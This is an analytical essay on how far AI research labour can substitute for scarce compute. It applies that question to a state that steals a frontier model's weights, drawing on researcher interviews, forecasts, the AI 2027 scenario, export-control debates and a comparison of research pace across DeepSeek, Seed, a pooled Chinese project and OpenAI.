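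Patel and Han also mention Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many such improvements in data just by trying them. The experiment's result is the most encouraging one for a state with abundant AI labour and few chips, but it may not hold for large models. The quality of each page matters for small models because they have little capacity, whereas large models can make use of worse text and may be left with too little after strict filtering. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was scarce but became worse than no filtering as compute grew. The experiment probably also understates the value of better designs, since many of them prevent breakdowns that occur only in very large training runs.

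Scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work, can improve results without any training. Epoch AI lists a 2023 estimate that individual improvements made after the main training run usually helped as much as using 5 to 30 times the training compute. Chen and colleagues' agents scored 29.4% with a shared survey of earlier research and 20.7% without it, though the researchers ran each version only once. But the agents in Anthropic's earlier project did much worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps.

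Tests of scaffolding mostly use inference compute, because the model has to attempt the tasks again each time. If the tasks last for days, a state with few chips would have to use much of its computing power on these tests too.

### Giving researchers different amounts of compute

Ho and Whitfill proposed giving research teams random compute budgets, but nobody seems to have published results from such an experiment. In February 2026, Epoch AI still listed the effect of a compute shortage on researchers as worth studying, along with tests of individual algorithms at larger scale. Patel and Han want someone to use larger models to repeat their comparison of data and designs.

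Chen and colleagues' system could run a small version of the experiment with AI agents. One team might have five agents and five chips, and another might have fifty agents sharing five chips. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so 48 hours of work by the larger team would cost at most $9,600, plus a few hundred dollars for the chips. If the fifty agents found much better methods than the five, that would be direct evidence that labour can make up for scarce compute, at least on problems of this kind.

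The expensive part would be finding out whether the methods still worked in large models, where a single test can cost millions of dollars.

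## What AI researchers expect when labour is abundant and computing power is not

No one has yet tested how AI research would go with far more labour and no more chips, so the closest substitute is to ask people who do the research what they expect. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies had replaced each employee, all as skilled as the original and 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. The company's compute for experiments and training would keep growing at the recent rate, and the copies would run on additional chips.

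Most of the five said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said compute was already holding research back because experiments were waiting in a queue. Overall, they thought AI progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

| Researcher | Speed-up of AI progress | From fewer bugs | From better experiment design | From smaller tests | From better use of chips and staff |
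|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 over 3 years, 2 to 2.5 over 10 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3.3 over 5 years | 1.5 to 2 | less than from fewer bugs | more than from fewer bugs | about the same as from fewer bugs |
| 3 | 20 over 60 years | 2 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10 over 3 years, 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 | 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | very large | little |
| 5 | 3 over 3 years, 5 to 10 over 10 | 1.05 | 1.1 to 1.15 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.05 |

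The years in the table are years of progress at the old pace, and most of the figures for separate gains apply only to the experimental part of a project.

Only one researcher gave the estimate of 20. The median of the researchers' estimates for ten years, or for the nearest period each gave, is about 3.3, a small gain from 900 times the labour. Davidson's production function, with equal weights and Davidson's preferred values, would give 10 to 30. Part of the difference is that the formula covers only software, whereas the researchers were estimating all AI progress, including progress from bigger training runs. Even so, most of them seem to have considered compute a tighter limit than Davidson does.

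The researchers' guesses for separate gains do not fit well with their overall guesses. Researcher 3's four gains multiply to at least 400, but the overall guess was 20. Researcher 5's multiply to about 1.5 at most, but the overall guess was 3 to 10, though faster coding and analysis could explain some of the difference. The interviewers found all five researchers through their own professional networks, and think the group best represents researchers who expect fast progress.

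The researchers disagreed about whether the gains would last. On Researcher 4's figures, the first three years' worth of progress would take less than four months, but the next seven years' worth would come at only about twice the old pace. Researcher 5 expected the speed-up to grow with time. If Researcher 4 is right, a state that stole a model would make rapid progress at first, then slow down until it had more chips.

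A state running stolen AI researchers could probably match the labour in the scenario. For a company of 1,000 people, 900 times the labour equals the thinking of 900,000 people. By the earlier estimate, China's H20s could supply more than that, unless the model needs many more tokens than a person for the same work. But the state would have to find chips to run its copies of the model, and its compute for experiments would start lower and might grow more slowly. The speed-ups the researchers expect in the scenario are therefore probably too high for such a state.

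### What the copies could save

The interviewers also asked how abundant labour might get around a shortage of compute. One way was to avoid bugs, which some researchers took to include any experiment that sets out to answer a misguided question. Reinforcement learning would benefit most, because it has more coding errors than most work. Large runs would benefit less, because engineers already remove most errors at small scale. Copies of the AI could also watch every experiment and stop the ones that were going badly. A thief would get nearly all of these benefits, since they depend on the copies' skill and attention, though the copies might make more mistakes on unfamiliar Chinese chips.

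The researchers disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so better judgement could make a huge difference. Copies of an AI could also read the entire research literature, which no human can. Another thought competent people already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in their results allows.

A thief would get the model's general judgement but not necessarily the company's records of what it had tried, including unpublished failures. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview about the risk of China stealing a superintelligence. In it, Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, argues that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure both their weights and their research secrets.

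Smaller tests would save a thief computing power too. Writing the code often takes longer than running a small experiment, so fast programmers could run many more of them. But it is hard to know which results will hold in a large model. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. A company that has tried the same ideas at both sizes has some basis for judging, while a thief with only the weights would have to use scarce chips to gain that experience.

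Estimates of the gain from using chips and staff better ranged from almost nothing to a hundredfold. The sceptics pointed out that companies already work hard to keep their chips busy. China may have more waste to remove, because its chips are spread across many firms. But much of that waste is beyond the copies' control, since they could schedule jobs well but couldn't make a firm such as ByteDance give up its chips.

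Some work needs little compute. One researcher said a shortage of talent limits fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for particular tasks, more than a shortage of chips does. A thief could do a lot of fine-tuning and work on prompts and scaffolding, because it would start with a strong model. Another researcher would have assigned most of the copies to write training data. This would use less experiment compute but a lot of inference compute, which the scenario supplied for free.

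### Other interviews and forecasts

Epoch AI's interviews bear less directly on compute because they were about whether AI could automate research. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) held hour-long interviews with eight researchers, four of whom had helped to develop large language models. Three of the eight raised compute as a practical obstacle even if AI became capable enough to automate research. They suggested that if automated researchers used a lot of compute, companies might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models.

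Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) held the largest set of interviews, with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those 11 researchers thought engineers could overcome the limit, while others thought it might prevent explosive growth. The question about constraints was open-ended, so the other 14 did not necessarily think compute was plentiful.

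In ten of the interviews, researchers gave limited compute as a reason to expect companies to keep their best models to themselves, since chips that serve customers cannot be used for research. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. Looking back in August 2026, Field (2026) says in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that the most common reason for doubting that AI would soon improve itself rapidly was not compute but the belief that AI still needs a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or taste.

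Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only 25 took part, 11 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. People with strong views on the subject may have been more likely to accept. The group also provides little evidence about the people who would run a Chinese project. One participant, a professor from China, said that Chinese companies cared mostly about applications and that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away.

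METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked for probabilities from eight people with experience of forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records on other questions. The median AI forecaster gave a 20% chance that progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When they were asked to suppose that AI did better than humans at month-long research projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. But if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the AI forecasters thought a tripling more likely than not.

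Both groups thought the supply of compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and expected the fastest gains to come from improvements made after a model's main training. This agrees with the view in Forethought's interviews that fine-tuning and scaffolding need labour more than chips. The study was a small pilot, though, and participants' answers to several questions differed by factors of a hundred or more.

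### Since research agents arrived

Some of these expectations are already out of date. Six of Owen's eight researchers expected that until 2029 AI would mostly assist them, without fully automating any significant task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's agents could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Together they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. People still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

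The researchers' views on compute have held up better. OpenAI says that compute limits progress and may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its chip use in August 2026 is stronger evidence than opinion. New security rules cut the compute for certain experiments on its Astra models by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently had other uses ready, like the queue one of Forethought's interviewees had described two years earlier. Experiments per researcher also reached a record that month, but OpenAI had more compute by then, so better agents may not be the main reason.

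*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic. Staff there informally reported that AI had made them 12 times as productive, while the company's progress only doubled. O’Shei attributes the gap to the need for chips, power and clean data to test ideas. That may be partly right, but the twelvefold figure could also be much too high. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, because the time AI saves can be misleading. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour instead of several days, even though the dashboard has little value.

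Today's agents also have trouble making good use of the compute they get. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked leading models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), moving an agent from weaker chips to H100s did not improve its papers, and their average score from an AI reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. If a state stole one of these models, the model's poor choice of experiments would limit the state's research before a shortage of chips did. A true automated researcher would choose experiments better, so a shortage of chips would matter more.

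### The slow corporations

A thought experiment from 2025, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, tries to correct for the difficulty of imagining so much labour. It begins by imagining much less. Three companies have the same total compute and different amounts of labour and time:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
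| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | the median at a leading company | the usual mix at a leading company | the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp is a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that work 50 times as fast, so they can do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year.

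SlowCorp's staff have only a week to plan, run and interpret experiments on an enormous number of chips, so they would surely waste most of the chips. The essay estimates that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. NormalCorp has 50 times as much time as SlowCorp and five times as many staff, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times as much of both as NormalCorp. Because this second step is at least as large as the first, it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and the essay's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects a much smaller gain has to explain why cutting labour would slow research so much more than adding labour would speed it up.

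One reader replied that SlowCorp would fail for a different reason. It would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher but would be using methods developed at companies with far fewer. If AI research had always had so little labour, people would have automated more of it and designed training runs that finish in a day. The reader thought SlowCorp would do much better in that case, but could not guess how much. This weakens the first step of the argument, because some of SlowCorp's losses come from the sudden shift to scarce labour.

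Another reader argued that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. This is the assumption that reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. The reply was that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. Training runs of 10²⁵ operations, about the size of GPT-4o's, would mean giving up a factor of roughly 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. By the earlier calculation, 100,000 H100e could run about 770 to 1,030 tests a month at 1% of that size, though these would miss discoveries that appear only in larger models.

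A more basic objection is that labour's contribution may level off however much compute there is. Once researchers are choosing nearly the best experiments and learning nearly all they can from each, thinking harder adds little, and human researchers may already be close to that point. The essay answers with a thought experiment about aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have the same computers. They could use the same reasoning to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help, and they would be wrong. It would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the human level. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise calls it a strong assumption that even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect.

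The aliens, however, would have more chips than they could use, whereas human researchers have experiments waiting to run. This queue is evidence that labour is no longer the only thing in short supply, so the next 50-fold increase in labour could well help less than the last one. It could still help substantially, since better researchers might replace half the experiments in the queue with more useful ones.

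Even if the twentyfold guess is right, it applies to companies with equal compute. After the earlier deductions for customers and unusable chips, a Chinese project would have between 1.65 million and 2.3 million H100e, about a fifth of NormalCorp's 10 million. If, as the essay assumes, each fast copy needs about ten H100s and copies use a fifth of all compute, the project could run about 33,000 to 46,000 copies. They would probably do far more with its chips than human researchers could, but AutomatedCorp would have the same advantage and five times as many chips.

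### A fixed pool of compute

In November 2026, one of the main reasons people disagreed about the future of AI was still that they disagreed about how much AI researchers could do without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind called this his biggest disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil described a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems have a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed outside data but use both more and more efficiently to improve AI, until perhaps ten years of progress take six months.

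Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years and said the evidence did not justify a higher figure. Kokotajlo put it above 50%, because full automation of AI research seemed close and would probably speed up progress a great deal. Ten years in six months is 20 times the old pace, the same as the highest estimate in Forethought's interviews.

Erdil assigns a low probability to a runaway process that continues through many orders of magnitude. A state with stolen researchers could gain a lot from much less than that. If the stolen researchers tripled the speed of its research, as the middle answer in Forethought's interviews suggests, the theft would be worth years of work even if Erdil is right that a runaway process is unlikely.

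## Scenarios in which a rival state steals a research model

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows a theft of this kind month by month. Its five authors wrote it as their best guess at how AI might develop, with supplements that give numbers for most of what happens. The two rivals are invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

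### The theft in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, the Chinese government begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. According to the footnotes, which Manuel reposted with the story on the Effective Altruism Forum, the companies at first share only ideas, because they are busy finishing work already under way. By the end of the year they share weights and divide tasks between data centres, so that one might train a new model while another runs experiments. More than 80% of new chips go to a guarded zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. About half of China's compute stays outside the project at first, because it runs services such as recommendation feeds or is scattered among many small clusters.

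In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that has tripled the speed of algorithmic progress at the American company OpenBrain, in February 2027. The Chinese company DeepCent has trouble running the model because its chips are weaker than OpenBrain's and come from several manufacturers. This makes them harder to link, and the training code for them is more complicated and fails more often. AI 2027 treats these problems as mostly a matter of effort and testing, which the stolen model can supply. Within about a month, DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs.

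Even so, in August DeepCent is moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10% of the world's AI compute, OpenBrain has 20%, and all American companies together have 70%. DeepCent's AIs make algorithmic research ten times as fast as it would be with humans alone, and OpenBrain's make it 25 times as fast. China is two months behind. OpenBrain's speed-up rose from 10 to 25 times over the summer, so two months of its work equals between 20 and 50 months of progress by humans alone.

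By these numbers, the pace of research is proportional to compute. According to the footnotes, DeepCent uses about three quarters of China's compute, or 7.5% of the world's, which is 38% of what OpenBrain has. Its speed-up is 40% of the American one. The difference in compute therefore accounts for the whole gap, even though DeepCent is also working with an improved version of a model that OpenBrain has already replaced. Either research depends on compute a little less than proportionally, or the scenario should have put China further behind.

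### The authors' reply to critics

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that China has excellent researchers and plenty of electricity, but "in the end, it all comes down to compute." It estimated that the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027.

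Even if the United States had five times as much computing power as China, an American company could have less than a single Chinese project. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China gathered two thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have 10%, at least as much as OpenAI. The AI Futures Project still expected an American lead because it thought the leading US company's share would grow to between 15% and 20%. It considers this forecast cautious because it assumed that the United States would keep enforcing its export controls poorly, that China would pool its chips quickly, and that American companies would hardly pool theirs.

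The reply also addresses the objection that Chinese talent could make up for the missing chips. In its model, a thousand times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only 25-fold. It concludes that a Chinese advantage in human talent of two to four times would make almost no difference.

This conclusion is too strong for the period before automation. In the Cobb-Douglas formula, a 25-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in labour corresponds to a weight of about 0.47 on labour. With that weight, four times as many researchers would nearly double the pace. But the conclusion is probably right after a theft, because both sides would have so much AI labour that a few thousand extra people would make little difference.

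### The forecast and the 2026 counts

The scenario's forecast of China's total compute has held up well. It projected that China would have 1.5 million H100e in mid-2025 and 3 million in mid-2026, which implies about 2.1 million at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk later counted 1.8 million inside the country at about that date, and 2.7 to 2.8 million including chips rented abroad. Epoch AI describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's total, which would make the total about 2 million.

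The forecast of China's share of the world's AI computing power was 12%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google holds the equivalent of around 5 million H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. On that basis, China's share was 9% or 10% without rented chips and 14% with them.

The authors were partly lucky, because some of their errors cancelled out. They expected China to double its stock in the year to mid-2026 with three kinds of chips:

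| Expected addition | H100e in the forecast | What later evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 smuggled GB300s | 450,000 | 150,000 to 300,000 at the usual 8-bit rate, depending on whether a GB300 means one chip or a board with two |
| 2 million Huawei 910Cs | 800,000 | Fewer chips, but each worth almost twice as much |
| About 1 million legal imports | 250,000 | Probably far fewer, since H20 sales stopped in April 2025 and China had bought no H200s a year later |

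The forecast shares look less accurate by late 2026. If the world's stock of compute grew 3.3-fold during the year, as it has on average since 2022, it is now about 66 million H100e, while Dean had forecast 40 million. On Pilz and Khan's figures, Chinese users have about 5 million of the 66 million, or 8%, and OpenAI has 4.5 million, or 7%. Dean had expected the leading American company to average 14% between April 2026 and March 2027. Both rivals therefore have a smaller share of the world's compute than in the scenario, but the American company is further below its forecast.

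The forecast was most clearly wrong about pooling. China has roughly as many chips as forecast, but it has not visibly begun to gather them. In the scenario, the guarded zone holds 2 million H100e by February 2027. The Huawei campus at Horinger, one of the largest AI sites that analysts have found in China, holds about 81,000, or 4% of that amount.

### Greenblatt's argument about theft and export controls

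Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view of compute through a different argument. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, he argued that if powerful AI came soon, China would probably steal the American models, so the quality of its own models would matter much less. He was responding to the many people who, in early 2025, concluded from DeepSeek's success that China was closer to the United States than they had thought.

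Greenblatt expected AI companies' security to be weak when AI could first speed up research labour tenfold, and only somewhat better when AI could outperform top human experts, so models of both kinds would probably be stolen. By the time AI was far beyond human ability, companies would probably have made theft too hard. A rival with the early models would differ from the victim mainly in how much compute it had, how long it took to adapt to the models and how well it used them. AI could help with the last two, so compute would matter most. Greenblatt concluded that export controls are particularly important, but that they must cover chips used for inference as well as those suited to large training runs.

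The claim about security still looks plausible. IFP wrote in 2026 that well-resourced state-backed groups can already steal model weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. Lifland and colleagues are more cautious and think China could "maybe" get the weights of a superhuman AI researcher.

On the day of the theft, the thief and the victim would differ mainly in compute. This becomes less true afterwards, because the victim keeps improving its model while the thief has to make its own improvements or steal again. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections after the theft, and China never gets the weights of Agent-3. Greenblatt assumed that China would also steal algorithmic secrets, which would narrow the gap. A thief that stole only the weights would lack those secrets, and more chips would only partly make up for that.

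Greenblatt is probably right that a thief could quickly adapt the model to run on different chips, since Huawei and DeepSeek already run large models well on Huawei's chips. Training is harder to adapt, as DeepSeek's delays on Huawei chips showed. A thief might therefore have its copies working within weeks but need months before it could run experiments efficiently.

The conclusion about inference chips is right, mainly because a new control on them could limit experiments, since much of current training involves inference, and would limit everything else a state might want to do with the model, from cyberattacks to running factories. The control would come too late to keep a thief from running enough copies. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, and those alone could run more than 100,000 copies of a large model.

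American policy has moved partly in the opposite direction. In December 2025 the government announced that it would approve sales of the H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. IFP estimates that it is nearly as good as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for many inference workloads, although Blackwells are up to five times better at the work that suits them best. In training, Blackwell clusters have about a 1.5-times advantage. H200s would therefore be useful to a thief both for running copies of the stolen model and for experiments.

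### Pooled chips against divided chips

The main objection to relying so heavily on the national compute gap is that companies and projects, rather than countries, run models. American compute is split among several competing companies, each of which uses much of its share to serve customers, whereas a Chinese government that had stolen an automated researcher could order its companies to work together. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. The article presents this as a sign of Chinese weakness, but it also means that China could roughly match OpenAI's compute by pooling all of its own.

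*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes a related argument about training. It compares AI chips to nuclear weapons, because a country can deter a rival without having as many warheads. It argues that China has enough chips to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000 at the time of writing, and might keep up as they grew to between 300,000 and 500,000. China could therefore reach "critical mass" despite having far fewer chips overall than the United States. CSIS expects this to become much harder by 2030, when a single run may need millions of chips.

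The idea of a critical mass of chips suits the final training run, which either has enough chips or does not. It fits experiments less well, because no number of experiments is enough. A project with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments, and the extra ones may find improvements that the other project misses. A thief would also start with a finished model, so it would first need to run experiments, not a giant training run.

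Pooling compute would still help a thief more than anything else it could do quickly. Excluding rented chips, chips serving customers and chips that do not work, a national project might have 36% to 52% of OpenAI's compute. This is close to the ratio of one half in *AI 2027*, although that scenario has a much larger American company and a much more centralised China.

The United States could also pool its computing power. In AI 2027, officials plan to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. That would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. The political and legal obstacles would be much greater than in China, and AI 2027 says it would be a nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted. But discovering a theft might overcome that resistance. Pooling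 would help the rival state most if the theft went unnoticed, but the theft would be hard to keep secret during a national mobilisation that thousands of engineers would know about.

### Policy positions that rest on the compute gap

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) centres its case for tighter export controls on the compute gap. It describes one future in which the United States closes the loopholes that give Chinese companies access to American chips and models, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are almost as good. Anthropic argues that better algorithms cannot replace compute, because finding them takes experiments that need compute, so a lead in compute becomes a lead in algorithms. It cites a study's estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry.

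Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that these policies would weaken, and it is so short of chips that it pays high prices for short-term capacity. Fewer chips for China would probably mean more for American customers, including Anthropic. These interests don't make its argument wrong, and the evidence from OpenAI's research also suggests that researchers lack enough chips for their experiments. But Anthropic also claims that algorithms are no substitute for compute, and economists have found no clear answer on whether that is true.

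The paper's recommendations cover chips, the copying of models through their outputs, and the export of American AI. They do not include securing model weights, although stealing the weights would give China the model itself, which is more valuable than any number of its outputs.

IFP treats the theft of model weights and China's access to compute as parts of the same problem. It estimates that the United States makes 50 to 100 times as much AI compute as China but has only about ten times as much available, because China also gets chips through approved sales, smuggling, foreign factories and cloud rental. As an example of rental, it cites the White House's claim that Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 on Nvidia GB300s in Thailand. IFP believes tighter controls could raise the tenfold advantage to well over a hundredfold, and that theft of weights could quickly erase the American lead in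 AI, which it puts at about eight months.

IFP does not sell models, but it campaigns for these controls, and it cites only forthcoming work for the tenfold figure. Its forecast of more than 100 to 1 is also far above the 11 to 1 that Anthropic cites for a similar policy. Part of the difference may be that new controls do not remove chips China already has, so the ratio of all chips would change much more slowly than the ratio of new ones. For new chips in 2026, IFP estimated an American advantage of 31 to 1 with no exports or smuggling, and less than 4 to 1 if the US allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's B300. Export decisions can thus change China's yearly supply by a factor of about eight.

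IFP's own figures suggest that more compute gives only a modest lead in time. It expects an increase from ten to a hundred times China's compute to add only "several months". It also estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls at least tenfold each year. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the compute could match a model within about a year if it had the same methods. A lead of eight months is consistent with this. If AI researchers made methods improve ten times as fast, the same tenfold gap in compute would give a lead of only about five weeks, even if the difference in ability stayed the same.

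### Four projects with the same model

The estimates in the earlier sections can be combined to compare what different organisations could do with one stolen model. Take DeepSeek as a typical strong Chinese laboratory, ByteDance's Seed as the largest one, a pooled national project, and OpenAI as a stand-in for the American company that built the model. The calculation needs these assumptions:

- DeepSeek has 87,500 H100e, Seed has 583,000 inside China, and OpenAI has 4.5 million. The national project has 2 million, near the middle of the range left after the earlier deductions.
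- Each uses 6% of its compute to run copies and 35% for experiments, as in Dean's forecast for late 2027.
- The model is the sparse one with 10 trillion weights from the copy calculation. At 230 tokens a second, each copy needs about 9.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's B200 has 3.2 for each H100e, so one copy takes about three H100e. All four organisations get this rate.
- Each copy does the work of 20 human researchers, because it thinks 20 times as fast.
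- Labour and compute have equal weights in the production function, and ρ is −0.2.
- A pace of 1 is that of a leading laboratory with 4,000 human researchers and engineers and OpenAI's present experiment compute, taken to be 35% of its chips.

| | DeepSeek | Seed | National project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute (H100e) | 87,500 | 583,000 | 2 million | 4.5 million |
| Copies | 1,750 | 12,000 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
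| Experiment compute (H100e) | 31,000 | 204,000 | 700,000 | 1.6 million |
| Research ceiling | 0.6 | 4.1 | 14 | 32 |
| Pace with these copies | 0.2 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 8.8 |

DeepSeek could never reach the pace that the leading laboratory had with human staff, however many copies it ran. Seed would roughly match that pace, the national project would move about four times as fast, and OpenAI would move almost nine times as fast. None of them comes near the pace it could reach with unlimited labour, because even 90,000 fast copies fall far short of that.

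The next table changes one assumption at a time for the national project, whose pace is 3.9 in the main calculation.

| Assumption changed | New value | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| How easily labour replaces compute | ρ = 0 | 9.4 |
| | ρ = −0.4 | 2.0 |
| Weight of compute | 0.45 | 5.2 |
| | 0.67 | 1.7 |
| Work done per copy | a tenth as much | 2.1 |
| | a hundredth as much | 0.9 |
| Copies per chip | a third as many, because of slow links | 3.0 |
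| | ten times as many, because the model is smaller | 6.1 |
| Division of compute | 10% for copies, 31% for experiments | 4.0 |
| Who has the model | Seed | 1.1 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.2 |

Research speed depends most on who gets the model. A national project does research about 23 times as fast as DeepSeek, whereas going from the harshest value of ρ to the mildest speeds research up by a factor of less than five. How computing power is split between copies and experiments hardly matters within this range.

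All four divide their chips in the same way, so the elasticity does not affect their relative pace. The national project moves at 44% of OpenAI's pace, Seed at 13% and DeepSeek at 2%, which matches the size of their chip stocks relative to OpenAI's. People who agree about the thief's chips should therefore agree about its relative position, even if they disagree about how far labour can replace compute.

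The national project's relative position depends heavily on how much compute OpenAI uses to serve customers. Dean's shares leave only 13% for this, but OpenAI used about half in 2025. If it still did, and the national project had no customers, the project would have about 89% as much research compute as OpenAI. If the US government instead pooled the chips of the five largest American developers, about 17 million H100e, the project would be behind by more than 8 to 1.

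The lowest numbers in the table may be too low. If DeepSeek has 200 human researchers, then by the same formula its current pace is about 3% of the leading laboratory's, yet Chinese models are only about half a year behind American ones. The formula covers only the discoveries a laboratory makes itself, and a follower can also copy other people's. A thief would keep learning from whatever its victim published or sold, so the gap would probably grow more slowly than the table implies. This help would shrink if the victim stopped releasing its best models.

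Without such help, a single theft would not keep the two sides level for long. Under the main assumptions, OpenAI's lead over the national project would grow each month by almost five months of progress at the old pace. It would regain an eight-month lead in less than two months, or in about three if ρ is −0.4. In *AI 2027*, China takes roughly a year to pool its chips and starts eight months before the theft. If a state began pooling only after it had the weights, its chips would still be divided among its companies when the stolen model was most valuable.
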